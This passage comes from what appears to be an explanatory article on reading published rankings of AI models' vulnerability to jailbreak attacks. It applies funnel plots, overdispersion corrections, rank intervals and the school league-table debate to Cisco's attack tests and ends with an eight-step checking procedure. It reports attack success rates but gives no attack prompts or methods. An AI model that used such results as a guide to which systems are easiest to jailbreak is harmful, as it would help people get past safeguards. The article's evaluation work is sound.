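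One correction multiplies the distance from the reference line to each limit by √φ. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* gives an example with 41 hospitals and an estimated φ of 4.39, which makes the limits about 2.1 times as wide. Several hospitals were outside the limits before the correction, but only two were outside afterwards, one with a high rate of adverse events and one with a low rate.

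Another correction assumes that true rates normally vary around the reference rate with a standard deviation τ, and replaces the standard error with √(standard error² + τ²). With a reference rate of 20% and a τ of 5 points, the limits are 20 points either side of the line at 20 prompts and 12.5 points at 100. They stay at least 9.8 points from the line, however many prompts the tester runs. When the correction is used to compare hospitals, small, ordinary differences between large ones therefore aren't flagged.

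*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* argues that such corrections should be a last resort. Overdispersion shows that the analyst doesn't yet understand what drives the rates, so the analyst should first look for a missing explanation. For hospitals, that might be how ill the patients were. For AI systems, it might be a separate safety filter, a different number of attempts or a judge that misclassifies one system's refusals.

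The correction can also hide the differences an AI buyer wants to see. In Cisco's test, φ is about 19, so the corrected 95% limits run from 12% to above 100%, and even o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 fall inside them. Variation between hospitals with different patients may be a nuisance, but if AI systems are tested on the same prompts and scored by a reliable judge, much of the variation is a real difference in safety.

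### Groups and the chaining trap

If the data don't support exact ranks, a tester can report the group of systems that are possibly the safest. In Cisco's test, these are o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as found earlier. The systems within the group are not ranked. The group is also more stable than a rank, because swapping two nearly equal systems changes both of their ranks but often doesn't change the group.

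A system is in the top group if the test results don't rule it out as the safest. A system with five successful attacks on ten prompts would also belong in o1-preview's group, because its 50% rate has a one-sided p-value of 0.13 against o1-preview's 26%. A vendor could therefore get a weak product into the top group by running a short test. The publisher can prevent this by setting a minimum number of prompts and labelling the group "not ruled out as safest" instead of "safest".

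Grouping systems by comparing only neighbours in the ranking can also put systems together that the data separate. Even if the data don't separate A from B or B from C, they may separate A from C, because the gap between A and C can be as large as the other two gaps combined. In Cisco's test, the data don't separate any of the five pairs of neighbours after a Bonferroni correction. Putting each system in the same group as the one above it would therefore produce a single group of six, including o1-preview at 26% and R1 at 100%.

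Letters can show the overlaps without this mistake. Two systems share a letter only if the tests don't show a difference between them, and a system can have more than one letter.

| System | Letters |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | a, b |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | b, c |
| GPT-4o | c, d |
| Llama 3.1 405B | d |
| DeepSeek R1 | d |

Claude shares a letter with o1-preview and another with Gemini, but o1-preview and Gemini have none in common, so the tests separate them.

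### The dispute over publishing league tables

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought official support for league tables was misplaced and wanted any published tables to carry warnings. The British government hoped to compare schools consistently across the country by adjusting for pupils' earlier results. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter considered this aim worthy but "generally unrealizable", because adjusted tables have many of the same weaknesses as unadjusted ones.

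The government published school league tables partly to help parents choose a school. Leckie and Goldstein (2009), in *The limitations of using school league tables to inform school choice*, point out that parents need to know how a school will perform when their own child takes the exams. The latest results available to parents choosing a school in England were from about seven years before their children would take those exams.

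Leckie and Goldstein used data from 266 English schools to measure how much this delay matters. They adjusted exam results for pupils' earlier attainment and background, then estimated a correlation of 0.64 between schools' adjusted results in 2002 and 2007. They used this correlation to predict results for 2014 from those for 2007.

| Comparison | Results for 2007 | Predicted results for 2014 |
|---|---|---|
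| Schools significantly different from the average | 168 of 266 (63.2%) | 9 of 266 (3.4%) |
| Pairs of schools significantly different from each other | 62.7% | 2.1% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the correlation covers a gap of five years instead of seven and the pairwise tests don't correct for the 35,245 comparisons.

Larger schools would not solve the problem. If ρ is the correlation between the two years and σ is the standard deviation of the schools' true results, then even with unlimited pupils the prediction has a standard error of

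σ × √(1 − ρ²)

With ρ at 0.64, the uncertainty about a school's future result is still 0.77σ, or about three quarters of the usual spread between schools. In *A note on 'The limitations of school league tables'* (2011), Leckie and Goldstein found that using several years of tables improved the predictions very little.

A buyer of an AI system has a similar problem if the developer replaces the tested version during the contract. More prompts give a better estimate of the current version's true rate, but they can't show what the next version will do. The buyer can at least test a new version as soon as it is available, instead of relying on an old table for seven years.

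*UK study* (2010), a University of Bristol announcement of research by Rebecca Allen and Simon Burgess, gives evidence for publication. They studied half a million children who chose secondary schools in 2003 and took their exams in 2009, comparing each child with similar local children at other schools. Parents who used the school tables did better for their children than they would have by choosing a local school at random. Unadjusted exam results were more useful than the adjusted tables. The benefit was small where local schools had similar results.

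This doesn't contradict Leckie and Goldstein. A weak guide can beat a random choice on average over thousands of families and still give little confidence about any particular pair of schools. The studies also measure different things, because Leckie and Goldstein adjusted for pupils' background and earlier attainment and the unadjusted tables do not.

Publishing tables may also push schools to improve, whether or not parents can use them. Wales stopped publishing its tables in 2001, while England continued. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, compared how exam results changed in the two countries after that decision. They estimate that ending the tables lowered results in Wales by 1.92 GCSE grades per student and cut the share of students with at least five good grades by 3.4 percentage points. They found no effect in the top quarter of schools.

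Burgess and colleagues found a similar fall on a measure that the tables had never included, so the difference probably did not come only from schools chasing the published figure. They found no consistent effect on how pupils were divided between schools by ability or income. Their estimate assumes that results in the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way. It also measures how schools responded to the tables, and schools could respond even if many of the individual ranks were wrong.

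Goldstein's recommendations varied. Goldstein and Leckie (2008), in *School League Tables*, called for an end to publishing league tables. Foley and Goldstein (2012), in *Measuring success*, recommended prominent "health warnings" and suggested that institutions could avoid some harmful side effects by using the tables only internally. By 2014, Goldstein accepted publication as long as the uncertainty was visible, and saw the tables mainly as a way to find institutions that need a closer look.

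His later position suits attack tests best. Buyers have a legitimate interest in how systems perform, and publishing the results may encourage developers to fix weaknesses. Both purposes can be served without numbered places that the data can't support. Intervals in the table itself are better than a warning in small print, because news reports can copy the order and leave out the warning.

### A procedure for checking a published ranking

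A reader can check a ranking in eight steps:

1. Find the number of successful attacks on each system. If the source gives only percentages, multiply them by the denominator and see whether the results are close to whole numbers. A rate of 87.5% can't come from 50 prompts, but it can come from eight.
2. Find each denominator and what it counts, such as prompts, attempts or conversations. Check what the tester did with blank responses.
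3. Check whether every system faced the same prompts, and whether the tester chose them before seeing any results.
4. Check that every system faced the same number of attempts per prompt, and that the settings were comparable.
5. Find out who or what judged the responses, and whether the tester measured the judge's errors separately for each system.
6. Calculate a Wilson interval for each rate, using the effective sample size if the prompts are related.
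7. Count the pairs that the ranking compares, divide 0.05 by that number, and test each pair against the result. Use the pairs that pass to work out the rank intervals.
8. Look for prompt-level data. If the systems shared their prompts and these data are available, use McNemar's test in step 7. Otherwise, use Fisher's test, which is usually less sensitive on shared prompts.

The check can end at any of the first five steps. If one system was attacked ten times per prompt and another only once, computing intervals won't make their order meaningful.

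### Checking Cisco's 2026 multi-turn test

The multi-turn results in Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems* are a useful test of the procedure because they average only about 97 conversations and 466 attacks per model. The test included 15 models, but the check below covers the nine listed earlier and ranks them only against each other.

Checking the ranking requires converting the published percentages into counts. Nova 2 Lite's rate of 7.89% would be 7.65 successes out of 97 conversations, so the rate must count individual attacks or a different number of conversations. The calculations here assume that every model had the average denominator and round to the nearest whole success.

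The choice of prompts may favour some models, and the judge's error rates are unknown. The models also didn't all receive the same messages, even when attacks shared a goal, because the attacker adapts to each response.

The width of the intervals depends on how closely attacks in the same conversation are related. If each conversation counts as one independent result, the Wilson interval is 4% to 15% for Nova 2 Lite and 6% to 19% for Claude Opus 4.5. Treating all 466 attacks as independent would make the intervals less than half as wide.

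Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/105, or about 0.00048. The table uses Fisher's test because the calculation starts from overall rates, not prompt-level results. The table gives rank intervals for the smallest and largest plausible sample sizes.

| Model | Multi-turn rate | Rank interval with 97 independent results | Rank interval with 466 independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
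| Nova 2 Lite | 7.89% | 1–4 | 1–2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.16% | 1–6 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.50% | 1–7 | 3–6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.68% | 1–7 | 3–6 |
| Nova Lite | 28.87% | 2–7 | 3–6 |
| Nova Micro | 30.85% | 2–7 | 3–6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 43.47% | 3–7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.35% | 8–9 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 88.30% | 8–9 | 9 |

The tests separate 18 of the 36 pairs among these nine models if each model has 97 independent results, and 29 pairs if each has 466. In both cases, Nova 2 Lite's first place is uncertain because the tests don't separate it from Claude Opus 4.5. The order of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is also uncertain, as is the order of Nova Lite and Nova Micro. The data support ranking Gemini ahead of Grok without reasoning only if the attacks within a conversation are close to independent.

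The strongest claim is that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning are more vulnerable than the other seven models in this test. Their attack success rates are at least 30 points higher than those of the other models. In Beyer and colleagues' experiment, two judges differed by 24 points on a single model, so a change of judge alone would be unlikely to reverse this order. It would also be unlikely to reverse the claims that Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 are safer than Grok with reasoning, where the gaps are 36 and 32 points.

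Nova 2 Lite's advantage over Nova Lite and Nova Micro is less certain. Sampling error can't explain the gaps of 21 and 23 points, but a judge that treated the models differently could. Checking a sample of responses from all three by hand would help settle this, and would be cheaper than running more attacks.

A buyer who only wants to know which models could be the safest can use a less strict threshold. Each model is then compared with 14 rivals, so the one-sided threshold is 0.05/14, or 0.0036. GPT-5.2 has a p-value of 0.003 against Nova 2 Lite, so even 97 results per model are enough to rule out GPT-5.2. Of these nine models, only Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 could still be the safest, if the judge treated them and the GPT models alike.
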